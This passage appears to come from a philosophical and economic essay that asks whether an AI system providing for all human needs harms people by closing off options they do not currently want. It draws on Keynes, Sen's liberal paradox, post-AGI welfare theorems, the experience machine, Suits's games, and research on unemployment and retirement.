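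Losing skills can also make it reasonable not to want an option. Suppose the gate has stood open for thirty years, but nobody in the town still knows how to store grain or treat an infection. A resident who knows exactly how she came to prefer the coast, and has talked to the last people who lived outside, will still prefer it because she would probably die if she left. Her preference passes the test of informed reflection, yet she has it partly because the system did everything for her that she would have needed to learn to do herself. The test therefore has to cover how she lost the ability to leave as well as the wish to. To keep the option open for her, the system would have had to teach her to live outside before she had any desire to go.

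## Abundance without autonomy in economics

Teaching residents to live outside would take time and resources, and nobody is asking for it, so it would be a waste by the usual standards of welfare economics. Welfare economists judge which outcomes are better for people, generally by taking people's preferences as given and assessing how well each outcome satisfies them. An outcome is Pareto efficient if nobody can get more of what they prefer without someone else getting less (Hausman and McPherson 1998).

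The town is efficient in this sense on both Monday and Tuesday, because every resident already lives where she most wants to. Economists might even favour the closure. If the system spent the money saved on road maintenance on slightly better breakfasts than anyone had thought to ask for, everyone would prefer Tuesday, and economists would call the change a Pareto improvement.

In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, Hausman and McPherson (2009) object that people's preferences may be unselfish or rest on false beliefs. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* defends the usual reply, which is to count informed preferences. But the woman on the coast may be well informed and concerned only with her own life, so neither side has given a reason to think the closure harms her.

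### Keynes's permanent problem

John Maynard Keynes doubted that people would live well just because they had what they needed. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), he predicted that living standards in the most advanced countries would be four to eight times higher in a hundred years. Even an eightfold rise requires growth of only about 2.1% a year.

Keynes distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever others have, from relative needs, which they satisfy only by rising above others. Relative needs might have no limit, but he thought people would soon meet their absolute needs well enough to turn their energies to other things. That would solve what he called the economic problem, the struggle for subsistence. But people would also lose their traditional purpose, because evolution had fitted them for that struggle. Their permanent problem would be how to live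 "wisely and agreeably and well".

Keynes dreaded the change to a life with little need to work. He thought nervous breakdowns were already common among the wives of rich men in England and America, who no longer had to cook, clean or mend and could find nothing more amusing to do. People might put the problem off by sharing the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week. He expected that, with more experience, they would use their wealth better than the rich of his day.

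Keynes criticised some of people's wants. He called the love of money as a possession "a somewhat disgusting morbidity", and he mocked people so concerned with the future that they love their cat's kittens more than their cat. On his view, someone could get everything she wanted and still live badly. But he was worried about how people would use their freedom, and abundance gives them more of it. The town's residents could still face the economic problem only beyond the gate. A resident who needed that struggle to give her life purpose would lose the struggle when the gate closed, though Keynes hoped people would outgrow the need.

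Rich countries have not yet tested his prediction on a large scale. According to Project Syndicate's *Labor’s Paradise Lost*, working hours stopped falling in the 1980s, and the well-off took most of the productivity gains after that. The best evidence therefore comes from smaller groups of people who live without work.

### Comfort and stimulation

Tibor Scitovsky's book *The Joyless Economy* (1976) explains how people could choose an unsatisfying life. People and animals often disturb their own rest to relieve boredom, though psychologists used to assume that they act only to remove a disturbance, such as hunger, and otherwise stay inert. According to Reason's 1977 review of the book, also titled *The Joyless Economy*, the best level of arousal is above zero.

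Scitovsky distinguished comfort, which spares people pain and effort, from stimulation, which relieves boredom. The Wilson Quarterly's *What Do Consumers Really Want?* summarises his view that affluent societies produced so much comfort that people grew bored and turned to television and shopping, which satisfied them only briefly.

Someone who always gets what he currently prefers could get stuck. Suppose an evening of television is always worth 5 to a resident, while an evening of violin practice is worth 2 in the first year and 9 after that. Violin evenings would average 8.3 over ten years, but if he asks each night for whatever he would enjoy most that night, he never takes up the violin. The system still serves him perfectly by the standard of satisfying his current preferences, because it grants every request.

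Scitovsky gives a reason to doubt that the residents are right to ignore "outside", which is the least comfortable place to live and perhaps the most stimulating. But an open gate would do little for people who always choose comfort, and a system meant to stimulate them might do better to close the coast. Scitovsky's psychology therefore supports giving people challenges more directly than it supports giving them options.

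The economist Amartya Sen connected Scitovsky's work with freedom, especially the freedom to change one's preferences. His *Rationality, Joy and Freedom* interprets Scitovsky as replacing the usual economic idea of rationality with critical self-reflection. A resident who comes to doubt his taste for comfort needs something else to try. That could be the violin, so his need is a reason to keep a variety of options open, but only sometimes a reason to keep the road.

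### The liberal paradox

Preferences can conflict with freedom even when nobody is bored or mistaken. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, considered three conditions on how a society chooses between outcomes:

1. The method must work whatever preferences people have.
2. If everyone prefers one outcome to another, so must society.
3. At least two people must each have one decision that is theirs alone, such as whether to sleep on their back or their belly.

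Amartya Sen proved that no method of social choice can meet three conditions at once: it works whatever people's preferences are, it ranks one option above another whenever everyone prefers it, and it lets at least two people each decide some personal matter for themselves. In his example, there is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, and two people, Prude and Lewd, disagree about who should read it.

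| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude thinks the book is indecent, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but he would rather have Prude read it.

If the choice is between Lewd reading the book and nobody reading it, Lewd should decide, so Lewd reading it ranks above nobody reading it. If the choice is between Prude reading it and nobody reading it, Prude should decide, so nobody reading it ranks above Prude reading it. But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it. Every outcome therefore ranks below another, and society has no best choice.

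If each man decides for himself whether to read the book, Lewd reads it, although both would have preferred that Prude read it. A system that always gave people what they unanimously preferred would make Prude read it, and he would lose the right to refuse.

Sen's third condition is so weak that the town can meet it on Tuesday, because residents still decide between the coast and the city. A stronger condition would also require that each resident decide whether to leave. Closing the road violates this requirement even though nobody wants to go, because the first condition means that it must hold whatever residents prefer. If closing the road brings no other benefit, leaving it open doesn't frustrate anyone's preferences. But if closing it would pay for the better breakfasts, everyone prefers the closure, and an economist has to choose between what the residents prefer and their right to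 decide whether to leave.

### Trading rights away

The economists Hillinger and Lapham objected that liberalism makes no general presumption in favour of individual choice when one person's choice affects another's welfare. Prude is worse off if Lewd reads the book, so on their view liberalism doesn't settle whether Lewd may. Sen (1971), also titled *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, replied that such a principle would protect a person's freedom only as long as nobody objected. Sen called it an "empty box" because it would demand nothing beyond what everyone already agrees on. One resident's dislike of people leaving would be enough to put everyone's right to leave in doubt.

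Julian Blau showed that the paradox arises only when people have "nosy" preferences about what others do. Sen hoped that people would learn to respect one another's choices. Such respect would remove the conflict between Prude and Lewd but wouldn't help with the breakfasts, since the residents want those for themselves.

In 1974 the philosopher Allan Gibbard weakened the liberal condition to allow people to trade their rights. Prude could promise to read the book if Lewd promises not to. Both men prefer the result, and neither has lost a right against his will. But after signing, Prude would still rather not read it, so someone has to make him keep his promise. Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) objects that the state would have to enforce the contract, so the law would have to make value judgements of its own.

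Enforcement matters even more in the town. A resident might trade her right to leave for a bigger house. She loses nothing by the trade while she is content to stay. If she changes her mind, she needs the right she gave up, and the system has to stop her at the gate to enforce the trade.

Prude and Lewd may not need a contract if Prude has to decide first. He knows that Lewd will read the book if he doesn't, so he reads it himself. Both men act freely, and both prefer this outcome to Lewd reading the book. This suggests that the paradox depends partly on treating a right as the power to settle which of two outcomes society gets. If a right is only a permission to act, what people do with it can depend on the order in which they act.

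Willing trades can also hurt people who take no part in them. Kaushik Basu's *Coercion contract and the limits of the market* (2007) looks for cases in which a government may override voluntary contracts to protect people's welfare, without appealing to a separate moral duty. The town may be such a case. If ten of its thousand residents sold their right to leave, each might gain and nobody else would notice. But if nine hundred sold it, the system might stop repairing the road, and the hundred who had kept the right could no longer exercise it.

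The philosopher Jonathan Riley proposes a different role for unanimous preferences in *Liberal Rights in a Pareto-optimal Code*. People use them to choose a code of rights, and then each person does as she likes within it. The residents might agree that anyone may leave, since none of them knows what she will want at sixty. A later agreement about breakfasts would not by itself entitle the system to close the road. But Riley's approach protects the right to leave only if the residents would choose a code that includes it.

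Christian List's *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* argues that Pettit's idea of freedom as non-domination is formally very similar to Sen's and runs into a version of the same paradox.

### Rights in a theory of markets

Elija Perrier, at the University of Technology Sydney, adds autonomy to the main formal argument for markets, the first welfare theorem. According to this theorem, if there are markets for everything people care about, nobody can influence prices, and everyone would always like a little more of something, then no rearrangement of the economy could make one person better off without making another worse off.

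The proof starts with an alternative that is better for one person and no worse for anyone else. That person could not have afforded her share, or she would have bought it. Nobody else's share can cost less than what they have now, or they could have used the money left over to buy something better. The alternative therefore costs more in total than everything the economy can supply is worth at current prices, so it was never possible.

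Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, asks whether this still works with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work. His model includes autonomy rights in what each person holds. The welfare of person i is

W_i(x_i, r_i, s)

where x_i is her ordinary goods, r_i is her rights and s is the institutions everyone shares. Each right may be priced, assigned or protected. The right to leave the town, for example, could be a ticket she buys, a permit the town gives her, or a law that stops the system from shutting the gate.

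The theorem requires seven conditions:

1. Before trading starts, someone settles whose welfare counts, including whether any AI system's does.
2. Every right that affects someone's welfare is priced, assigned or protected.
3. AI agents choose what is best for the people they act for, or an added cost corrects their choices.
4. Nobody can manipulate other people's autonomy, beliefs or preferences without compensating them or being subject to institutional control.
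5. Prices and institutions take account of where goods come from, how good they are, who is liable for them and whether the AI systems involved are aligned.
6. Nobody can influence prices, people buy the best they can afford, and AI tools use the same resources in every outcome under comparison.
7. Welfare varies continuously, and some small change in the things people can buy would always make them better off.

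The original proof then works almost unchanged. Rights that people buy count against their budgets like any other good, and Perrier holds the assigned and protected rights fixed when he compares outcomes.

The town fits these conditions poorly. As the only supplier, the system can set prices. If it shapes what people want, it may also violate the fourth condition. If the residents had everything they could want, the seventh would fail too, but this would be harmless because nobody could be made better off.

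Suppose the second condition fails because the right to leave is not priced, assigned or protected. Keeping the road open would cost each resident 1 unit of goods, and the right to leave is worth 3 units to her, so she would gladly pay for the road. But the road stays shut, even though everyone can buy the houses and food they want at the going prices. The proof fails at its first step because the better alternative was not for sale, rather than too expensive.

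Perrier concludes only that the theorem no longer guarantees an efficient outcome. The outcome may still be efficient. For example, if the right were worth only half a unit to each resident, closing the road would waste nothing.

He makes similar claims about manipulation and about AI agents that pursue the wrong goals. He also shows that if such an agent's scores for a person's options are never wrong by more than some amount, the option it chooses is worse for her than her best option by at most twice that amount. The woman rates the coast 10, the city 8 and the farm 6. An agent whose scores are wrong by at most 1 might give both the coast and the city 9 and send her to the city, which she rates 2 points below the coast. It would never send her to the farm, because it could score the farm no higher than 7 and the coast no lower than 9. The limit covers only where she ends up, so handing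 over the decision counts as a loss only if W includes a value for making it herself.

### What the theorem assumes

Perrier assumes, rather than proves, that autonomy is part of welfare, and builds this assumption into W. He defends it by arguing that satisfying a want a person formed herself is better than satisfying one someone else induced, and that people value autonomy for its own sake. Someone who rejects those claims can accept the proof and still say that the woman on the coast has lost nothing.

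The theorem also doesn't show which rights people should have. Suppose the town gives every resident a right to live on the coast, in the city or on the farm, but gives nobody a right to leave. Perrier holds assigned rights fixed, so he compares this outcome only with others in which nobody may leave. The town could therefore count as efficient under the theorem even though residents can't leave. Perrier acknowledges that an outcome that is efficient under one set of institutions may be worse than what people could have under another.

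Putting a price on a right can also satisfy the theorem, even if only the rich can afford that right. Pareto efficiency does not measure how fairly goods and rights are distributed. Economists usually address fairness through the second welfare theorem, which states conditions under which a government can reach any efficient outcome by redistributing wealth and leaving the rest to markets.

Perrier's follow-up on that theorem, also titled *Post-AGI Economies* (2026), argues that redistribution may not be enough. He calls a right non-fungible if no amount of goods could exactly make up for a change in it. If an outcome depends on such a right, and nobody assigns, enforces or protects it, prices and transfers alone can't achieve that outcome. For example, a government could not make up for the lack of a right to leave by sending people money.

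The definition doesn't establish whether any right is non-fungible. A resident whose family has always lived beyond the gate might refuse to give up the right to return for any payment. But the woman on the coast would accept a better breakfast in exchange for her right to leave, so if her preferences determine her welfare, her right is easy to replace.

### A theory of value after AGI

In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (preprint, August 2026), Keyun Ruan of Harvard's Human Flourishing Program proposes that preferences no longer be the final measure of value. Ruan defines the value of an action or institution as the difference it makes to people's and communities' lasting ability to flourish. Flourishing here covers physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being.

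Agency is part of value in this theory. A person should have meaningful options, understand their consequences, be able to refuse or exit, be free to revise her aims, and have a say in governing the systems that shape her choices. The closure is therefore a loss even if no resident would ever leave. Ruan argues that preferences are poor evidence of welfare when an AI system can create the wants it then satisfies.

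Ruan compares two firms that use identical AI to halve the hours of human work needed per unit of output. Both increase their profits. One quickly lays off workers and uses AI to monitor those who remain. The other shares its profits, shortens the working week and lets employees help redesign their jobs and contest automated decisions. The firms score about equally on ordinary financial measures, but Ruan's theory can rank the second higher because its workers keep more security and control.

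The theory also sets minimum standards, or floors, and other benefits, such as better breakfasts, can't make up for breaching them. The floors for agency include freedom from manipulation, meaningful consent, exit and the right to appeal to a human being. But Ruan suggests several ways to enforce the floors, including vetoes and steep penalties, and some protect less than others. If the penalty for closing the road is 100 points per resident, a system that could provide 101 points of other benefits would still close it, whereas a veto would keep the road open.

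Ruan gives no general formula and leaves the weights and floors to democratic, professional and community decisions, so it is hard to say what the theory implies about the town. Exit might require only that a resident can move from the coast to the city, or it might require that they can leave the system's care altogether. If the residents decide which definition applies, they could vote to lower the floor and then close the road. Ruan recommends protections for minorities, which would help a resident who wanted to leave, but in the plain case no resident wants to.

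Critics may also find the theory paternalistic, since it counts exit as good for people who don't care about it. Ruan replies that relying on preferences isn't neutral either, because it favours those who already have more and accepts whatever wants people's circumstances have given them. That reply is fair for people whose wants the system has shaped, but less convincing for the woman who has always loved the sea.

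Ruan accepts that institutions will game any measure they use as a target. For example, a system rewarded for letting residents leave might keep that option open while they forgot how to survive outside. Independent audits and changing indicators could make such gaming harder, though Ruan doesn't claim they would prevent it.

### Autonomy in the welfare function

Suppose an economist defines the woman's welfare as the value of her home plus 1 point if she can leave the town. Her welfare then falls from 11 on Monday to 10 on Tuesday, so the closure counts as a loss. But the economist chose to add that point. It can't come from the woman's preferences, because in the plain case she doesn't care about being able to leave. Someone has to argue that being able to leave is good for her anyway, and people disagree about that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic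 Justice* similarly says that theorems in this field help to clarify values but don't show that anyone must endorse them.

The extra term is more useful when residents do care about leaving, because it can represent a real loss that market prices miss, as with the road nobody sells. Economists who use the term must also state how much they think autonomy is worth, so others can challenge the figure.

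Any fixed figure, however, implies that a large enough gain would justify the closure. As with Mitelut and colleagues' sum of agency, the system can make up for the closure by improving her home, and a very capable system will often be able to find such an improvement. A strict floor prevents this trade, but it would also forbid closing the road for a month to stop an epidemic. Economists would have to write exceptions into the floor, and the welfare function gives them no way to determine which are justified.

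The extra term also leaves the decision with whoever maximises the function. A system with this goal would open the gate only while its calculations favoured doing so, so the woman's right to leave would be another thing she depended on the system for. Sen's liberal condition would give her the decision regardless of the total. Perrier's protected rights could do the same, but only if some institution can stop the system from shutting the gate, and his theorem assumes that institution exists.

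## Purpose and achievement when nothing is lacking

Keynes feared for people who no longer had to struggle for a living. They would lose the need to act, which is different from losing an option. A person loses that need when the things she cares about will turn out equally well whatever she does.

Losing an option and losing the need to work can happen separately. Suppose a flood washed away the only road from a farm before the AI system came to town. The family there could no longer leave, but they still had to plough to eat. Once the system began to feed everyone, they could still plough but no longer had to.

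| | People still have to provide for themselves | The system provides everything |
|---|---|---|
| The road is open | The town before the system | Monday |
| The road is closed | The farm after the flood | Tuesday |

The system, not the closing of the gate, made work on the coast and the farm less necessary. Closing the gate did remove the option of being in need, but that option was limited if residents could return whenever they liked, since a resident who can walk back to a full larder goes hungry outside only by choice. An open gate doesn't provide the real necessity that purpose may require, but if a chosen hardship is enough, she may be able to find one on the coast.

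### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked whether people would plug into a machine that could give them any experience they wanted, such as writing a great novel, while they floated in a tank. In his 1989 version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes, they would plug in for life and forget having done so. Everyone else could use a machine too, so nobody would have to stay behind to help others. The argument runs like this:

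1. If only how life feels from the inside could make it go well, a person would do best for herself by plugging in.
2. Most people who consider the machine would rather not plug in.
3. The best explanation is that something besides experience, such as contact with reality, makes their lives go better.
4. So experience is not all that matters to how well a life goes.

Most of the dispute is about step 3. People's preference for reality counts as evidence that reality is good for them only if nothing else explains the preference better. Since 2010, several researchers have looked for other explanations.

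Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, presented Nozick's 1974 version of the thought experiment to 79 students, and 84% preferred reality. About a third of those who refused the machine gave reasons that ignored the thought experiment's terms, such as the worry that the machine might break down.

Felipe De Brigard reversed the question by asking students to imagine learning that they had spent their whole lives in a machine and could now leave it. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54% would have left if they knew nothing about their real lives, 13% if they would wake up in a maximum-security prison, and 50% if they would be a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. De Brigard concluded that people prefer the life they are used to, whether or not it is real. In a later chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he mentions aversion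 to risk as another possible influence.

The prison result shows little, since someone who values reality may still prefer a pleasant illusion to prison. More surprisingly, students were no more likely to choose a rich, real life in Monaco (50%) than a real life they knew nothing about (54%). But De Brigard had only about 24 students in each group, so that difference is one person.

Weijers tried to measure how much of people's reluctance to enter the machine comes from preferring the status quo. Only 16% of his students chose the machine in Nozick's version. Rewriting the story to remove distractions raised this by 16 percentage points, and asking about a stranger called Boris instead of the students themselves added 12. Weijers then told students that Boris had already spent half his life in a machine, so that neither choice would preserve the status quo. That added another 12 points, bringing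 the share who chose the machine to about 55%. Preference for the status quo therefore explains part of the reluctance in Nozick's case, but less than a third of the total shift across Weijers's versions.

The philosopher Basil Smith doubted that this preference is a bias, because people can reasonably want to keep their friends and their homes. *There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers, 2019) tested how much existing relationships matter. Of 140 Americans, 42% thought it would be best for them to accept a permanent place in a machine. In a second group of 101, who imagined that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own, 68% thought so. Many people who refuse the machine may therefore care more about particular people in reality than about reality in general.

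In these cases the machine also offers more pleasure, so someone could choose it and still think that reality matters. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) described Boris, who would be equally happy in the machine or in real life, and 73 of 81 participants said he should choose real life. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good. It adds that anyone who isn't certain that only pleasure matters should choose reality when both lives are equally pleasant. However, Rowland had asked participants to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. Most people seem to give reality some weight, but many would give it up for enough pleasure.

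### Wants met in reality

Most of these reasons for refusing the machine don't apply to the town. The woman on the coast has a real house and real neighbours, and nobody has deceived her about them. People are also more willing to accept something that makes them happier if it leaves them in the real world. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found that 29% of people would accept the machine, but 53% would accept a pill that made them happier without creating a virtual world.

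In *Experience Machine*, Bramble (2016) interprets Nozick as arguing against both hedonism and desire-based theories, and as thinking that well-being includes something like an ability to interact with reality. The residents have that ability, since they can swim, bring up children and rearrange the furniture.

Nozick also imagined a "result machine", which is closer to the town's system. It would produce in the real world any result that a person would have produced herself. He found "their living of our lives for us" the most disturbing thing about such machines. The system can mend a neighbour's roof if the woman wants it mended, but if she wants to mend it herself, the system can satisfy her only by leaving the roof alone or teaching her how. Even then, she knows that it could finish the job in a minute if she asked.

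### Games in utopia

The philosopher Bernard Suits thought that people who lacked nothing would play games. The hero of his book *The Grasshopper* (1978) is the idle insect of Aesop's fable, who refuses to work for the winter. Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Mitchell observes in *Reconsidering The Grasshopper* that researchers who study games often cite only this definition.

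A golfer wants to get a ball into a hole. Suits calls this her prelusory goal, meaning a goal one can describe without mentioning the game. The Marginalian (2026) quotes him explaining that winning, by contrast, makes sense only in terms of the game. The easiest method would be to carry the ball to the hole, but the rules forbid this. The golfer accepts them because she wants the challenge they create. An essay in the New Statesman (2019) makes the same point about a mountain climber, who would refuse a helicopter ride to the top.

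Suits then imagines a utopia where machines produce whatever people ask for, so all activity would be "voluntary and intrinsically valuable", in the words of Research Outreach's *Envisioning Utopia*. One utopian, John Striver, wants to build houses, although he could have a house at once without building it. Another, William Seeker, wants to do science, although the computers already hold every answer, so he chooses not to look the answers up, as people do with crosswords. Both are playing games because they choose a needlessly hard way to get something they could have immediately. The Grasshopper concludes that game playing is the ideal of existence, because it is what people would do once they had no need to do anything else.

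That seems too strong, since people could also listen to music or talk to their friends, and neither is much like golf. But Suits's definition helps describe the option the town's residents lost. Suppose a woman leaves while the gate is open. She grows her own food and refuses the system's, but she would take a feverish child back to the hospital. By Suits's definition, her farming is a game but her approach to medicine is not. The system could make her farming necessary by refusing to let her back in, but that would take away her option to return. A policy meant to give people something they have to do can therefore conflict with one meant to keep their options open.

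### Chosen obstacles and real ones

Chess suggests that people can go on enjoying a challenge long after machines have surpassed them. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Burke (2026) notes in *What if Everything Goes Right?* that people still play widely, but that top players now have to study computers' moves. He describes professional chess as largely the art of imitating a machine. Top players may therefore have less room for originality than they once did.

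An achievement seems to require difficulty and skill, and obstacles people choose for themselves can provide both. Beating an equally good opponent at chess is as hard as it was before Deep Blue beat the world champion. But most chess players also have jobs, families and people who rely on them, so the fact that chess enriches their lives doesn't show that games could give purpose to a life without any of those things.

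Chosen obstacles are a poorer substitute when the point of an activity is to help someone. Suppose a doctor in the town wants to diagnose patients herself, although the system does it more accurately. She would be accepting an unnecessary obstacle that puts her patients at risk. She could become very skilled by practising on simulated patients instead, but she wouldn't cure anyone.

Suits saw a problem of this kind at the end of the book, where the Grasshopper fears that many utopians would find life worthless if they learned they were only playing games. They might persuade themselves that handmade houses were better than machine-made ones, or that scientists had to solve problems that had already been solved.

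This doesn't mean that a system should leave some problems unsolved for people's benefit. A firefighter's work has a purpose because buildings catch fire, but she would be wrong to wish for more fires. She can be glad to have a year without fires and still miss the work. Similarly, curing every disease would be worth doing even if it meant a real loss for doctors.

Games can also create obligations that nobody invented for the sake of a challenge. A choir that nobody needs may still need its only tenor on the night of a concert. He chose to join, but staying at home now would let the others down. The system could supply a better recording of his part, but the other singers may want him to sing it.

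### Which purposes survive

In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the philosopher John Danaher welcomes the end of paid work because he thinks work is bad for most people and getting worse. He worries more about automation in the rest of life, because if machines make the discoveries and solve the moral and political problems, people contribute much less to knowledge and to the good in the world.

Danaher compares two responses. In a "cyborg utopia", people merge with technology so that they can keep contributing. In a "virtual utopia", they stop trying to keep up with machines and devote themselves to games and other pursuits with little at stake beyond the activity itself. He prefers the virtual utopia, partly because merging with machines might preserve the competition and pressure that make work bad. People who play chess in his virtual utopia make real moves, develop real skills and have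 real friends, unlike people in an experience machine.

He also draws on Nozick's idea of a framework within which people could found, join and leave many different communities. This gives people something to do besides games, since they can work out how they want to live together and build a place to do it. It also gives the system a reason to keep the road open, because some people might one day want to found a community without the system, and they couldn't if it had closed the only place for one. Danaher's response to losing the need to act therefore depends partly on keeping options that perhaps no one uses now.

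Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers a more extreme world, in which people would have lost many of their practical reasons even for leisure activities. They would not need to go to the gym to get fit, for example, if a pill had the same effect. Technology might also let people adjust their own minds so that they never felt bored. Since people could then easily feel purposeful, Bostrom asks what could still make a life interesting or give it a purpose.

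Bostrom's first answer is pleasure, which he thinks we shouldn't dismiss. Few people seem to find it enough. In a 2021 study at a Chinese university, only 5.3% of participants thought it would be a good future if every sentient being were plugged into a machine that gave constant pleasure and nothing else. Bostrom adds that people could have much richer experiences than they do now, and could do things for their own sake. They could also give themselves artificial purposes, as players do in games.

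Bostrom thinks some purposes might also survive through people's ties to one another and to their traditions. Suppose a woman promised her dying father that she would look after his garden herself. The system could grow better roses, but it couldn't keep her promise for her. This is a stronger example of purpose than golf because she didn't invent the task to give herself something to do.

Purposes like hers last only while people care who does a thing, not just whether it gets done. If her father had just wanted a good garden, the system could have taken over. A system able to adjust people's minds could make them stop caring who tended the garden, or make them care in order to give them a purpose. The security of the purposes that survive in Bostrom's world would then depend on how much control people have over what they want.

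### Keeping choices consequential

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, discussed this problem in a series of essays on "fun theory" in 2008 and 2009. In "Free to Optimize", he argues that people want to improve their lives by their own efforts. A superintelligence that kept stepping in could take away their chance to do so, even if each intervention helped. He suggests that it could instead improve the rules of people's surroundings and let them act within those rules. In the town, the system might make the soil fertile and the rain reliable, then leave the farming to the farmers.

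"Amputation of Destiny" discusses Iain M. Banks's novels about the Culture, a rich civilisation in which people live alongside far more intelligent machines called Minds. Yudkowsky objects that the Minds do most of what matters, which leaves the humans as minor characters in their own civilisation. These humans have an enormous range of options, including leaving the Culture, so they are a clear example of people losing significance without losing options.

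Like Gerald Dworkin, Yudkowsky thinks an extra option can do harm. In "Harmful Options", he argues that it can give people one more temptation to resist. A farmer may want to save his crop himself, but if the system offers to do it whenever a leaf turns yellow, he has to keep refusing. He could ask it to stop offering until the harvest is in, much as Ulysses asked his crew to tie him to the mast, and then the system wouldn't have to decide for him that he needed a challenge.

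The farmer's choices can have real stakes even if a failed crop wouldn't leave his family hungry. But a powerful system also decides which failures to prevent. If it lets a barn burn down so that carelessness has consequences, the owner can fairly ask why it didn't put out the fire. Residents could agree in advance on when the system should not intervene, which would be one of the most consequential decisions they could make.

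### Hope and work

Chapman's *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe* (2026) is less worried than Suits's Grasshopper. A eucatastrophe is a sudden turn of events that prevents a disaster, and Chapman imagines one in which AI solves people's problems. Some people fear that they would then have nothing to look forward to and become listless consumers. Chapman replies that hope was never a good source of meaning, because it distracts people from the present. People lose old meanings and find new ones all the time, and he thinks they might find such a world more meaningful than this one.

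His reply works better for someone who is always waiting for life to begin than for someone planting an orchard. The planter finds the digging worthwhile now because of the trees she expects later. If the system could produce a full-grown orchard overnight, she could still enjoy digging, but she would lose one of her reasons for it.

Chapman also argues that only a minority find their work meaningful. Many people enjoy the company at work but not the work itself, and he suggests that an improved village life could give them the company without the tedium. But AI may also take work from the minority who find it meaningful. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares jobs' exposure to automation with how satisfying and meaningful workers find them. In data from 2013, the jobs easiest to automate tended to be less satisfying. Data from 2023 no longer showed this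 pattern, and the exposed occupations included teachers and therapists.

### People who already live without work

In September 2026, four researchers at Google DeepMind published *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review of what happens to people who don't work or don't need to. It covers studies from regions including Europe, the United States, China and the Gulf states, and begins with a recent US poll in which 67% of respondents said that people need jobs to have purpose and dignity.

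The evidence on unemployment seems to support the 67%. Losing a job makes people less satisfied with their lives and harms their mental health, and lower income doesn't fully explain this. A study of plant closures in Denmark found that workers' risk of death was 79% higher in the year they lost their jobs and still 11% higher 20 years later. Yet some research finds that unemployed people's day-to-day mood is about the same as that of people with jobs, because they spend more time on leisure. A system that monitored only residents' moods could therefore miss a large fall in their life satisfaction.

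Besides income, jobs give people status, a timetable and shared goals. An Australian study of unemployed people found that financial strain was the best predictor of their well-being, but that these other benefits mattered too. Social contact was not a significant predictor, so Chapman's village would have to offer people more than company.

In several American and Swedish studies, 85–89% of lottery winners kept working, even though the average prize in one American study was $7.2 million. Many Swedish winners took a few weeks of unpaid leave at a time or cut their hours. People seem to value work for more than money, but would like more control over how much they do. However, these winners still had employers who needed them, whereas in the town they might not be needed by anyone.

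Retirees are the main evidence that people can live well without a job. More than 90% of American retirees say they are satisfied with their lives. In one study that followed people through retirement, about 70% showed little change in well-being, 25% declined and then recovered, and 5% improved. But retirement speeds up cognitive decline. It also slightly reduces people's sense of purpose on average, although those who leave hard jobs with little autonomy often gain purpose.

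Volunteering can help with both. Some studies of older people found benefits from one hour a week, and the benefits were greater when volunteers felt appreciated. An hour a week replaces only a small part of a job, but these volunteers were presumably doing something useful, unlike Striver, whose houses were unnecessary.

Whether people wanted to stop working makes a large difference to how they fare. Between 20% and 30% of retirees feel that they were forced out, for example by illness or redundancy. They report worse physical and mental health than voluntary retirees, even when researchers control for differences in health, income and type of job. One study of mothers found that those who stayed at home but wanted a job were the worst adjusted, worse even than those who worked mainly because they needed the money and would rather have been at home.

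Chan and colleagues attribute these differences to agency and choice. But people who left work voluntarily also got what they wanted, unlike those who were forced out. This is clearest in the study of mothers, where what mattered most was whether their situation matched their wishes. Getting what they wanted could therefore explain much of the pattern, even if options have no value of their own. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to study people who are all glad not to work, and compare those who could get a job if they tried with those who couldn't. The woman on the coast would belong to the second group.

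Other people's expectations also affect how much unemployment hurts. In a German study, unemployed people became more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement age and began to count as retired, although their income and daily routine hardly changed. British research found that unemployment hurt people less when others around them were also out of work. The town's residents wouldn't have to feel ashamed of being out of work if nobody there had a job, so they would probably suffer less than the studies of unemployment suggest.

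The studies of retirees may err in the other direction. Retirees can look back on decades of work and feel that they have earned their rest, while children in the town will never have a job to retire from. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes from largely post-industrial societies, where people grow up expecting to work. They think this evidence will be most useful during a transition, or if AI takes only some people's jobs. It is much less informative about people several generations into abundance.

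The research on financially dependent spouses is relevant to the town for another reason. Women with their own incomes are more likely to leave unhappy marriages, but no more likely to divorce if they are satisfied. The means to leave seem to matter most once people want to leave, and by then it may be too late to acquire them. Women's standard of living falls by 45% on average after a divorce past age 50, compared with 21% for men, partly because many women gave up years of paid work to raise children.

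A whole population can become dependent in a similar way. Citizens of the Gulf states had well-paid government jobs and reported high well-being until oil prices fell in the 2010s. Many then struggled to move into private jobs, and when people protested cuts to subsidies on necessities, the authorities often responded with repression. The town's residents would be even more exposed if the system began to provide less, because they have no other employer and have had no road out since Tuesday.

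## AI objectives that keep human options open

If a system acts only on what residents ask for, it will not reopen the road until somebody wants to leave, and by then nobody may know how to live outside. Some researchers therefore propose that AI systems instead aim to protect what people are able to do. Sharma and colleagues draw a similar lesson from their study of Claude conversations. A system with this aim also doesn't need to find out what anybody wants, because keeping many futures within a person's reach helps her whichever one she prefers.

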